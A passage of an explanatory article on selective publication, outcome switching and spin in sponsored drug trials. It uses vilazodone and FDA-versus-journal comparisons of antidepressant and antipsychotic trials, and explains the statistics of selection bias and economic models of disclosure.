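# Selective publication and outcome switching in sponsored research

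## How a sponsored study becomes a publication, and where bias can enter

Companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products. These studies tend to favour the company's product more than similar studies with other funders do, a tendency called the funding effect. Most of the research on it comes from medicine, where a drug's manufacturer usually designs, finances and reports the trials that decide whether the drug reaches the market. Such a company, called the sponsor, can bias the evidence by withholding an unfavourable result, reporting a different measurement from the one it planned, describing a weak result in strong words, designing the trial to favour its product, or altering the data. Developers of AI models are in a similar position, since they test their own models and choose which results to release.

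Trial 248 of the antidepressant vilazodone (Viibryd), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in January 2011, illustrates the problem. The sponsor randomly assigned 533 outpatients with major depression to one of three doses or to placebo for eight weeks. The primary outcome, which the sponsor named in advance as the test of whether the drug worked, was the change in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates 17 symptoms of depression. Vilazodone did not beat placebo. In *Deputy Office Director Decisional Memo*, the FDA's record of its reasons for approval, Unger (2011) wrote of this trial and four others from the same phase of testing that "none were even close".

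Journals published full articles on the two later trials that succeeded, one in 2009 and one by Khan, Cutler and colleagues in 2011, but none on trial 248 or the other four unsuccessful trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) lists all five as unpublished and gives no entry for any of them in a trial registry, a public database where sponsors record their trials. By its figures, the five unsuccessful trials enrolled 2,050 patients and the two successful ones 877. A doctor who searched the journals when the drug went on sale would therefore have missed the trials with about 70 percent of the patients.

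The FDA put its reviews of the drug on its website, and *Vilazodone* (Laughren, Gobburu and colleagues, 2011), a journal article by FDA staff, summarised the five trials that September. In three of them, neither vilazodone nor an established antidepressant included for comparison beat placebo. The FDA counts those trials as failed rather than negative, because they could not have detected a working drug. Trial 248 had no such comparison, so the FDA staff thought its negative verdict uncertain. Still, to learn that Trial 248 had taken place, a prescriber had to know about the FDA's files and read them.

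### Choosing the question

A trial's design can favour the sponsor before any data are collected. The sponsor decides what to compare its drug with, and it may choose a placebo when doctors need to know whether the drug is better than the ones they already prescribe, or a rival drug at a weak dose. It may also choose a test that is easier to pass, such as a non-inferiority trial, in which the new drug succeeds if it is not worse than the rival by more than a fixed margin. An analysis led by John Ioannidis of Stanford found that industry uses non-inferiority designs more often than other funders do in head-to-head trials, according to EURETINA, the European society of retina specialists.

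Vilazodone's two phase 3 trials, the late trials on which approval rests, compared the drug only with placebo. Unger remarked that the company had made "no effort to show a benefit in comparison to other antidepressants".

This is favourable design. Outsiders can detect it without confidential documents because the article has to state what the trial compared, but they need to know the field well enough to notice which comparison is missing.

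The sponsor also chooses how many trials to run. According to Leo (2006), the FDA's rule at the time required two positive trials for approval, however many the company ran. Vilazodone had two positive trials out of seven. The FDA saw all seven and approved the drug because it found the two successes convincing, though Unger called the size of the benefit "at best, only modest".

### Writing the protocol and registering the trial

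The sponsor then writes the protocol, which fixes the design, the primary outcome and the analysis before the trial starts. Naming one primary outcome in advance matters because a depression trial measures many outcomes, and with enough measurements one of them may well favour the drug by chance.

The vilazodone trials show how closely a legitimate change of outcome can resemble a misleading one. In trial 248, patients on the highest dose did somewhat better than those on placebo on another questionnaire, the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which the protocol listed only as a secondary outcome. The sponsor then made the MADRS the primary outcome of its phase 3 trials. *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review* (Levin, 2011), another of the FDA's documents on the drug, dates the agency's agreement to December 2005, about two months before the first of those trials began. The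 sponsor took a hypothesis from old data and tested it openly on new patients. In phase 3, patients on vilazodone also did better than those on placebo on the Hamilton scale, so the change of scale does not explain the trials' success.

Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than the planned ones, or changing their rank, without saying so. The sponsor would have done this if it had instead published trial 248 with the MADRS result at the top and the Hamilton result at the bottom or nowhere, even if every number in the article had been correct.

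Detecting a switched outcome requires a record of the plan that predates the results. Regulators have the protocol, but everyone else depends on a registry entry, and for a long time there was often none. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it until leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication, a policy they announced in 2004. In 2007, Congress made registration mandatory for many trials. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that enforcement of that law was lax and that many journals still published trials registered late or not at all.

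### Running the trial and analysing the data

Doctors at many sites enrol patients, hand out the pills and record the scores. At this stage someone can invent patients or scores (fabrication), or alter or drop real ones (falsification). A journal's referees normally see the manuscript but not the patients' records, so they can't easily detect this. Government inspectors can compare a clinic's records with the data the sponsor submitted. For vilazodone, FDA inspectors examined four investigators and the company itself, with access to the records of 311 patients, about 35 percent of those in the two phase 3 trials. According to Unger, they found minor deficiencies and judged the data reliable. However, inspectors check only a sample, and here they drew it only from the trials that supported approval.

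Once the scores are in, statisticians calculate two figures that readers often confuse, the p-value and the effect size. The p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. The effect size measures how big the difference is, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, which is the typical spread of patients' scores.

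Vilazodone happens to supply a neat illustration. In one phase 3 trial, patients on the drug improved by 2.5 points more than patients on placebo on the MADRS, with a p-value of 0.009. In trial 248 the patients on 20 mg also improved by 2.5 points more than patients on placebo, with a p-value of 0.06. Only the phase 3 result counts as significant, mostly because each of its groups had about 230 patients and the groups in trial 248 had about 130. The effect sizes are nearly the same. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, calculate effect size as

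g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

where t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error and the two n's are the numbers of patients. On that formula both results come to a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. (The comparison flatters trial 248 somewhat, since its sponsor tried three doses and this is the best of them, on a secondary outcome.) A trial without a significant result therefore still carries information about how well a drug works, and anyone who wants an average over all trials needs it.

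Bias can enter through the choice of analysis method, especially the method for handling patients who drop out, as about a quarter did in one of the phase 3 vilazodone trials. One common method uses each dropout's last score as their final score. Another uses a statistical model of the scores from all visits. If the sponsor picks the method after seeing which one favours its drug, the result is biased even if the data are accurate. The FDA can detect this because it receives the raw data. Its statistician reanalysed both phase 3 vilazodone trials with the second method and reached the same conclusion. Readers of the journal article can't make this check because they don't have the data.

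### Reporting to the regulator, and to everyone else

At this point a sponsor has much less freedom in what it reports to the FDA than in what it publishes. The FDA has the protocols on file, so it knows which trials took place and what each was supposed to measure, and it could notice if a sponsor left one out of its application. Levin records that in 2009 the agency and the company agreed that the five earlier vilazodone trials would not count in support of the drug, but that the company would still submit a full report on each.

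A sponsor can choose not to write up a study for a journal. Selective publication means that the result decided whether the study appeared. Nonpublication is the broader term for a completed study with no public result, whatever the reason, and the reason is often hard to establish. Vilazodone passed from Lipha to Merck to GlaxoSmithKline, back to Merck and on to smaller companies, so its final owners may have had little interest in writing up trials that an earlier owner had run. The sponsor is not always responsible. Turner and colleagues (2008) could not tell whether companies had failed to submit negative trials or journals had rejected them.

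Some trials fall between published and unpublished. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, finished a trial in March 2003 in which neither dose differed significantly from placebo. Wyeth's synopsis of the trial (2005), which the company posted on a website for trial results, lists "None" under publications. Turner and colleagues still count the trial as unpublished in their 2022 article because they looked for journal articles that a clinician could reasonably find.

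Two other desvenlafaxine trials, each negative on its own, were published only in a journal article that pooled them, handled dropouts differently and led with a significant result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) treats this practice as a separate form of reporting bias.

If the sponsor does write an article, outcome switching and spin can bias it. Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data warrant, such as an abstract that calls a drug effective after it failed on its primary outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of 105 antidepressant trials, distinguishes spin from outcome switching. A careful reader can catch spin by comparing the abstract with the results section, but a switched outcome can't be detected from the article alone. The researchers could identify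 switched outcomes only because they had the FDA's reviews. Few of the articles that Turner and colleagues examined in 2008 used the term "primary efficacy outcome", so Turner's team had to treat the first comparison reported as the main one.

### Where a complete record exists

The FDA has a complete set of trials because it requires one before a company can sell a drug. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in support of an application, state their methods in advance, report the results using those methods, and hand over the raw data. Researchers can therefore compare the full record with what the journals published. Turner and colleagues did this in 2008 for 12 antidepressants and found that the journals had overstated the drugs' benefits, although Psychiatric News noted that each drug still beat placebo.

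The FDA's record stops at approval, so it omits trials that a company runs on a drug already on sale. It was also hard to get, because researchers had to request the reviews of older drugs under the Freedom of Information Act. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a meta-analysis of FDA data, relied on such requests for six antidepressants. The documents lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. A company website supplied the missing figures for four of them.

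Elsewhere, researchers piece together partial lists of studies from ethics committees, funding agencies and registries. In fields where nobody has to declare a study before it begins, there may be no list at all. Outsiders then don't know the denominator, which is the total number of studies, published or not, so they can't say what fraction reached print.

### False results or missing ones

The biases differ in whether they make the published figures untrue, and in what an outsider needs in order to find them.

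| Bias | Are the published figures true? | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable design | Yes, but they answer a convenient question | Knowledge of the field |
| Fabrication or falsification | No | Patients' records or raw data |
| Outcome switching | Yes, but they are not the planned test | The protocol, or an early registry entry |
| Selective publication | Yes, but others are missing | A list of all the trials |
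| Spin | Yes, but the wording misleads | The article itself |

If sponsored research tilts towards the sponsor, the cause could be false results or missing true ones, and each needs a different remedy. Inspectors who check patients' records can catch falsified data. They found the vilazodone phase 3 trials sound, but their work could not help a doctor who had never heard of the other five vilazodone trials. A public list of trials would have helped that doctor, though it would do little against a company that made up its data.

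## How leaving results out biases honest data

Selective publication can make a drug look better than it is even if every published figure is accurate. A reader who averages the published trials is averaging a sample that someone picked by its results, and elementary probability is enough to calculate the error. Similar arithmetic applies to outcome switching and to reporting the best of several attempts. It is harder to explain why readers don't allow for the missing results, a question that economists have studied since about 1980.

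### Publishing only the successes

Suppose a company runs many trials of one drug, all the same size. Chance makes some estimates of the drug's effect too high and others too low, and over all the trials these errors cancel. They stop cancelling if the company publishes only the statistically significant results in its favour, because a trial is more likely to pass that test when luck has pushed its estimate up. The average of the published estimates is then

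θ + σ × φ(c − θ/σ) / (1 − Φ(c − θ/σ))

θ is the drug's true effect, and σ is the standard error, the typical distance between a trial's estimate and θ. The cut-off c is the number of standard errors above zero that an estimate must reach to count as significant, 1.96 in the usual test. φ(x) is the height of the standard normal (bell) curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the share of trials that reach significance, known as the power.

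Each estimate equals θ plus σ times a random draw from the bell curve, so a trial succeeds when its draw is above c − θ/σ. The average of all draws above a point a is φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)). The formula's second term is therefore the average draw among successful trials, multiplied by σ to convert it into units of effect size.

Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.10, as it would be with two groups of 200 patients. Then θ/σ is 2 and c − θ/σ is −0.04. The standard normal curve has a height of 0.399 at that point and an area of 0.516 to its right, so about 52 percent of the trials reach statistical significance. The sampling errors in those trials average 0.399/0.516, or 0.77 standard errors, so their estimates average about 0.277. That is 39 percent above the true effect, even though nobody has reported a false number.

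Companies and journals usually publish some failed trials. Out of 1,000 such trials, 516 would succeed and 484 would fail, and the failures would average 0.12. If the company published all the successes and 30 percent of the failures, the 661 published trials would average about 0.24, which is 21 percent too high. If it published only 30 percent of the successes as well, the average would not be inflated. Leaving out trials for reasons unrelated to their results gives readers less data but does not bias the average.

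The same calculation for other true effects, with the standard error still at 0.10, gives the following figures.

| True effect | Trials that succeed | Average of the successes | Average if 30% of failures also appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 85% | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The successful trials of a useless drug look much like those of a fairly good one. The drugs differ in how often their trials fail, which a reader who sees only the successes can't know. To get two positive trials, a company would have to run an average of 80 trials of the useless drug, 12 of the drug with an effect of 0.10, or four of the drug with an effect of 0.20.

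Pooling more published trials makes the average look more precise without removing its bias. With 25 published successes of the drug whose true effect is 0.20, a conventional average would typically have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.32, which excludes the true effect.

Larger trials reduce the exaggeration. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the proportional exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, and that it falls as power rises. They count significant results in either direction, but in the example above, those in the wrong direction are too rare to change the answer. Four times as many patients would halve the standard error in the example and cut the exaggeration from 39 percent to about 1 percent, because 98 percent of the trials would succeed,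 leaving few failures to hide.

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6 percent power. Its significant results exaggerated the true effect 9.7 times on average, and 24 percent of them pointed in the wrong direction. Readers often make the mistake of being especially impressed when a small, noisy study reaches significance. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example with a true effect of 0.20 and 33 people per group, where an estimate has to reach about 0.49, nearly two and a half times the true effect, to count as significant.

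Van Zwet and Cator reproduce a plot of more than a million z-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) from articles in the medical database Medline. Nonsignificant values, those between −2 and 2, are strikingly scarce. They then collected 732 z-values from 51 articles that reported preliminary tests before anyone had picked the significant ones, and small values were the most common there. They attribute the shortage in the Medline data to selective reporting. Part of it could instead arise because researchers try to plan studies large enough to produce significant results, and the plot can't show whether authors, sponsors or journals did the selecting.

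A reader who knows about the bias still can't fully remove it from a single significant estimate. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no formula applied to a significant result gives an unbiased estimate of the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimate towards zero, but the right amount of shrinkage depends on how large effects in the field usually are. A reader has to learn that from somewhere other than selectively published studies.

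### Choosing among outcomes and attempts

A company can also report results selectively within a single trial. Suppose the drug does nothing and the trial measures k independent outcomes. Each has a 5 percent chance of reaching p < 0.05 by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23 percent for five outcomes and 40 percent for ten. Only about half of these flukes favour the drug, so the chance of at least one favourable result is 12 percent for five outcomes and 22 percent for ten, compared with 2.5 percent for a single outcome named in advance.

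Outcomes in real trials are seldom independent. The two depression scales in the vilazodone trials rate many of the same symptoms, so a patient who improves on one will probably improve on the other. Because correlated outcomes tend to succeed or fail together, they lower the chance that at least one will favour the sponsor by luck. If every pair among the ten outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would drop from 22 to about 14 percent. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, it would be 2.5 percent, the same as for a single outcome.

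Outcome switching helps a sponsor more often when a drug works a little than when it doesn't work at all. If the true effect is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.10, a trial with one outcome succeeds 52 percent of the time. That rises to 77 percent if the sponsor can pick the better of two independent outcomes.

Choosing the highest of several scores introduces bias even without a significance test. If ten candidates are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the highest score will average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The figure is 0.56 for the better of two, 1.16 for the best of five and 2.51 for the best of a hundred, so the first few extra attempts add the most bias. The best of ten trials of a useless drug, each with a standard error of 0.10, would show an effect of 0.15 on average. The same bias arises when an AI developer tries many variants of a model on a public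 leaderboard and keeps the top score.

Trial 248 of vilazodone, with its three doses, gives a sense of scale. If all three had worked equally well, the best-looking one would have overstated the effect by about 0.07 standard deviations on average, a sizeable share of the roughly 0.25 it showed. (The excess would be larger if each dose had had its own placebo group, but the three comparisons shared one, and so were correlated.)

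### Guessing how much is in the file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem." Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, describes an extreme case in which journals contain the 5 percent of studies that are false positives while the other 95 percent sit in researchers' file drawers. Because nobody can count the unpublished studies, Rosenthal asked how many there would have to be to overturn a published finding.

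The method adds up the z-values of the k published studies and divides by the square root of the number of studies, which gives a z-value for all of them together. Each hidden study, assumed to have an average z of zero, adds nothing to the sum but makes the divisor larger. The combined result stops being significant, on a one-sided 5 percent test, once the number of hidden studies reaches

N = (sum of the z-values)² / 2.706 − k

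where 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the cut-off for that test. In Rosenthal's examples it would take more than 3,200 hidden studies to overturn one set of 94 published studies and nearly 50,000 to overturn another of 311. Numbers like these reassure people, because it seems absurd that so many studies could be lying in drawers.

Rosenthal's formula is weak because it assumes that the hidden studies average zero. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, objected that if journals prefer significant results, the studies left over are not a random sample and their average can't be zero. In Rosenthal's own extreme case, 1,000 teams test a useless treatment and only the 50 that succeed by luck publish. Their z-values average 2.06, and the formula gives about 3,900 as the number of hidden studies needed to overturn them. Only 950 studies are hidden, but they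 cancel the published ones because their average is slightly below zero. A reader who trusted the formula would be confident that a useless treatment worked.

The method also addresses only whether an effect exists, so a drug can pass it easily even when the literature inflates its effect by 39 percent. Iyengar and Greenhouse preferred to model the selection itself. They assigned each result a probability of publication that depended on how it turned out, estimated the effect under that assumption, and then varied the assumption to see how much the estimate changed. This is a more honest way to handle the bias, but the analyst still has to guess how a result affects its chance of publication, because nobody has observed that relationship.

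### Why silence does not give the sponsor away

In theory, selective publication should not mislead rational readers. A company would publish good results, so readers should take silence as a sign of bad ones, and the company then gains nothing by withholding them.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who has counted the apples in a box that buyers know holds between zero and 100. The seller may stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unraveling, because the sellers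 with the best boxes disclose first and each disclosure makes the sellers who are still silent look worse. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. Milgrom noted that the result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a variation, the buyer can absorb only k of the N pieces, and the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer is still not deceived, because he knows N and assumes that every missing piece is no better than the worst he has seen. Milgrom suggested studying the case where N is random and nobody can verify it, but left that to others.

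Readers of research usually don't know how many studies were run. A doctor who finds two published trials of a drug does not know whether the company ran two or seven. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem: why company managers are reluctant to release earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information and can't prove it. Investors therefore can't treat silence as proof of bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no information.

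How many can hide depends on how common real ignorance is. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give the equation, which comes from a 1988 article by Jung and Kwon. With no cost of disclosure it is

q × (μ − τ) = (1 − q) × (area under F from the lowest value up to τ)

where q is the probability that the seller knows nothing, μ is the average value of the product, F(x) is the probability that the value is below x, and τ is the threshold below which an informed seller stays silent. If we apply it to Grossman's apples, with every number from zero to 100 equally likely, it reduces to τ = 100 × √q / (1 + √q). If half the sellers have never counted their apples, those who have counted keep quiet about any box with fewer than 41. If one seller in ten has not counted, the threshold is 24. Even if it is only one in a hundred, sellers with fewer than nine apples stay silent.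 A small amount of honest ignorance thus gives cover to a good deal of concealment.

Buyers in this model still pay what unlabelled boxes are worth on average. Sellers who hide bad boxes gain at the expense of sellers who truly don't know, whose boxes buyers undervalue. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), later economists extended the idea to people who hold an uncertain number of results and may disclose any subset, which is close to a company's position with its trials. Unraveling fails in these models too.

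Companies may also withhold results because disclosure is costly, since someone has to write the article and publishing may help competitors. Bertomeu and colleagues treat Dye's model, in which a company may have no information to disclose, as a special case where the cost of disclosing is either zero or infinite. They allow any cost in between, known only to the person who decides whether to disclose. A company then discloses only when the value of its news, minus the cost, exceeds the value the market assigns to a silent company. Full disclosure can still occur with positive costs if very bad outcomes are common enough, because the market then values silent companies so low that even a company with poor news prefers to disclose.

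### When the sponsor also decides how much research to do

These models assume that the evidence already exists, but a sponsor also chooses how many studies to run. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, found that this choice can lead the sponsor to disclose everything. If readers can't see how much research the sponsor did, they expect a certain amount and suspect that any missing results are failures. The sponsor then has to do more research than it would if readers could see the amount, and in equilibrium it discloses all of it. The sponsor is worse off, but the public may gain from the extra studies, so a law that forced disclosure could do harm by removing the reason to run them. Henry also identified cases in which the sponsor withholds evidence, and mandatory disclosure looks better there. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, obtained a similar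 result for a sender who learns in secret and has limited scope to misreport. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender found.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who wants approval for a treatment and an evaluator who approves it only if its expected effect exceeds some threshold. There are two cities, and in each the treatment's effect is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A treated patient's score is that effect plus the patient's health without treatment, which is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. An honest researcher tests one patient in one city. The top score of 2 occurs a quarter of the time, and when it does, the evaluator expects an average effect of 0.75 over both cities. A selective researcher tests one patient in each city and reports only the higher score. A 2 is then reported 44 percent of the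 time, and the evaluator, who knows about the selection, lowers the estimate to 0.71.

An evaluator who requires an effect of 0.73 would approve the honest researcher's treatment a quarter of the time and would never approve the selective researcher's. Both sides would be better off if the researcher could promise not to select, but the promise is not credible, because the researcher would gain by breaking it if the evaluator believed it. The paper calls this a credibility crisis. If the evaluator requires 0.6, however, both gain from the selection, since the higher of two scores carries some information about both cities.

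The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows there were two tests and discounts by the right amount. Experiments suggest that people discount too little. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested a related version of the model, in which the researcher uses private information to choose the sample. Participants in the researcher's role behaved much as the theory predicts, but those in the evaluator's role did not, and the researchers always profited from the chance to manipulate. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simpler game in which the sender holds one piece of information and may reveal it or keep silent. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding worked because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least until they had repeated feedback on their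 mistakes. Doctors who read about a drug in a journal rarely get such feedback.

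## Regulators' files compared with journal articles

Readers could correctly discount a sponsor's favorable results if they knew about all of its trials. The FDA's reviews list the trials behind each approved drug, so researchers can look for a journal article on each trial and note what is missing or differs from the review.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues published the best-known of these comparisons in 2008. They extracted all 74 short-term placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo on the primary outcome, 24 negative, and 12 questionable. Some of the questionable trials had found no significant benefit on the primary outcome but had found one on several secondary outcomes, and the FDA classed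 others as failed trials.

Next they looked for the articles in databases and the reference lists of reviews. When they found nothing, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline for reply. They matched trials to articles by drug, doses, number of patients, length of treatment and principal investigator's name.

Journals published 37 of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36, 22 had no article of their own, 11 had an article that presented the trial as a success, and three had an article consistent with the FDA's judgment. Someone who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes (94 percent), whereas the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51 percent).

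Editors do not appear to have turned away the unpublished trials simply because they were small or poorly designed. The unpublished trials had a median of 146 patients and the published ones 153, and the companies had written all the protocols to international guidelines for trials of this kind. The problem was not confined to a few manufacturers, since each of the 12 drugs had at least one trial that was either missing from the journals or presented there as a success, contrary to the FDA's judgement.

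In the 11 articles that presented a failed trial as a success, the drug had not beaten placebo on the planned primary outcome, and the authors put a different, significant result first. This practice is called outcome switching. Nine of the articles omit the planned result, and two mention it further down.

Turner's team then calculated the average effect size from the articles and from the FDA's reviews of all 74 trials. It was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the reviews, so the articles overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. Among the 12 drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11 percent for controlled-release paroxetine to 69 percent for nefazodone.

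Because the bias differed so much from drug to drug, it also distorted comparisons between them. Mirtazapine had a larger effect size than venlafaxine in the published data (0.57 against 0.51) but a smaller one in the FDA's data (0.35 against 0.40). Neither difference is large enough to prove that one drug is better, but a doctor who used the journals to choose between them would have favored the one with the weaker FDA results.

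The same data allow a rough split between missing trials and rewritten ones. By the FDA's figures, the trials that journals published had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15, which is the pattern that selection by significance would produce. If every article had simply repeated the FDA's numbers, then, readers would have seen 0.37 where the complete record gave 0.31. The missing trials thus account for about 0.06 of the inflation, and choices that authors made inside the articles account for the other 0.04. (The split is only approximate, since each average weights the trials a little differently.)

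### The Swedish files

Swedish regulators had made a similar comparison five years earlier and concluded that a different practice caused the damage. In *Evidence b(i)ased medicine*, Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues examined 42 placebo-controlled trials of five selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class of antidepressants that includes fluoxetine (Prozac). Because they worked at the regulator, they had an advantage over outside researchers and could read the companies' full trial reports and protocols.

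Of the 42 trials, 21 found the drug significantly better than placebo, and journals published 19 of those as separate articles. Of the 21 trials without a significant result, journals published only six as separate articles. Another 11 of these appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, and four were never published.

Some companies also published the same trial more than once. Twenty-one of the trials contributed to at least two publications each, and three of those contributed to five each. For one drug, authors pooled two groups of trials and published each pool three times, with different lead authors and no cross-references. A reviewer who took these for separate studies would count the same patients repeatedly. Melander's team therefore averaged the published trials twice, once without duplicates and once with the duplicates that an outsider probably couldn't have recognised.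 The two averages barely differed, so duplicate publication had little effect on the estimates in this set of trials.

The choice of analysis had a much larger effect. A trial's statistician can count everyone who entered the trial (an intention-to-treat analysis) or only those who completed it as planned (a per-protocol analysis). Suppose 100 patients take the drug and 100 take placebo, and 30 in each group drop out. If 42 of the remaining patients on the drug and 28 of those on placebo respond, a per-protocol analysis gives response rates of 60 and 40 percent, a gap of 20 points. An intention-to-treat analysis that counts dropouts as failures gives 42 and 28 percent, a gap of 14 points. The companies had given the Swedish regulators both analyses for nearly every trial. Only two of the articles on single trials gave both, and the rest tended to give the per-protocol figure.

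For two of the five drugs, every trial in the file had been published in some form, but the published results still made the drugs look clearly better than the file did. The exaggeration must therefore have come from how the authors analysed and reported the data. Melander and colleagues concluded that selective reporting was the major cause of bias in their material.

The Swedish result seems to contradict the American one, in which missing trials contributed more to the bias. Much of the disagreement arises because the Swedish team counted a trial as published if it had appeared in a pooled article, and the American team did not.

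### Other drugs for mental illness

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case, because so many of their trials fail. Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, made the same comparison for eight newer schizophrenia drugs. The FDA had reviewed 24 trials and found 16 of them positive. Journals published 20 of the 24, all as successes. Yet the average effect was 0.48 in the journals and 0.44 in the FDA's reviews, a difference of 8 percent that could easily be due to chance. These drugs work better against schizophrenia than antidepressants do against depression, so their makers had fewer failed trials to leave out.

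One of the four unpublished trials had succeeded by the FDA's standard. In trial 115 of ziprasidone (Geodon), which had more than 400 patients, all three doses of the drug beat placebo. But patients in the trial who took haloperidol, a much older antipsychotic, improved more than those on ziprasidone on four of five rating scales. No other trial before approval had compared ziprasidone with both placebo and an antipsychotic already on the market. The FDA rejected ziprasidone in 1998 because it could disturb the heart's rhythm and had no demonstrated advantage to offset that risk. The agency approved it only later. A count of positive and negative trials would count this trial as positive, although it contained the result that a doctor choosing between the two drugs most needed.

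The articles on iloperidone (Fanapt) have a similar omission. In all four of its trials, the FDA's reviewers found it significantly worse than the established drug the sponsor had included for comparison, and the articles do not report this. In one of the trials, the planned test combined the patients on 8 and 12 mg a day and was not significant, with a p-value of 0.065. The article leads with the result for the 12 mg group alone, which had a p-value of 0.047, and gives only that p-value in its abstract.

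The results for antidepressants in anxiety disorders fall between those for depression and schizophrenia. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Review identifies reporting bias in anxiety disorder trials*, journals published 40 of the 41 trials that the FDA judged positive and nine of the 16 that it did not. Six of those nine articles showed outcome switching or spin. The published effect size was 15 percent too high.

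### Antidepressants approved after 2008

Turner and colleagues studied antidepressants again in 2022 to see whether companies had changed how they published trials since registration became compulsory. They examined 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. As in their earlier study, half the trials were positive, and journals published all of those accurately.

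Journals published seven of the 15 failed trials of the newer drugs as failures, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The count for the older drugs is four of 37 in the 2022 article and three of 36 in the 2008 article.) Of the other eight, six had no article and two appeared only in the pooled article on desvenlafaxine. All eight were trials of desvenlafaxine or vilazodone. The researchers found no missing trials and no switched outcomes for levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, both of which the FDA approved in 2013.

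The inflation of effect size was 0.10 for the older drugs and 0.05 for the newer ones, whose average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's reviews. Vilazodone accounted for most of the remaining inflation, with an effect of 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the reviews. *An Update on Reporting Bias in the Antidepressant Literature*, an earlier conference abstract by Turner, Alavi and colleagues on the same four newer drugs, found that the inflation was statistically significant for the older drugs but not for the newer ones. The later article omits that test because it treats the two averages as independent, although they come from the same trials.

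The smaller inflation is weaker evidence of better conduct than it looks, because the newer trials were larger. They had a median of about 440 patients, three times as many as the older ones. If companies hid failures as often as before and the same share of trials succeeded, the selection formula in the previous section implies that tripling trial size would cut an inflation of 0.10 to about 0.06. The rise in honest reports of failed trials is a better sign of improvement because it does not depend on trial size in this way.

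The result also depends on which doses the analysis includes. When the researchers kept only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both averages came to 0.33 and the inflation disappeared. They warn that this is not reassuring, because the FDA approves the doses that worked best in the trials, so the narrower analysis excludes much of the unfavourable data.

The study can't show what caused the improvement. The new registration rules are an obvious possible cause, but lawsuits and bad publicity had focused on antidepressants in particular, so companies might have become more careful without them. The researchers also could not extend the series, because at the time the FDA had approved no later drug as a stand-alone treatment for major depression.

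### Missing trials and disguised ones

These four comparisons make it possible to count the failed trials that disappear from the published record. The table gives the number of trials the FDA judged negative or questionable and the average effect size of all the trials in each set.

| Drugs | Trials not positive | No article | Presented as a success | Reported as the FDA judged them | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals |
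|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants, for depression | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
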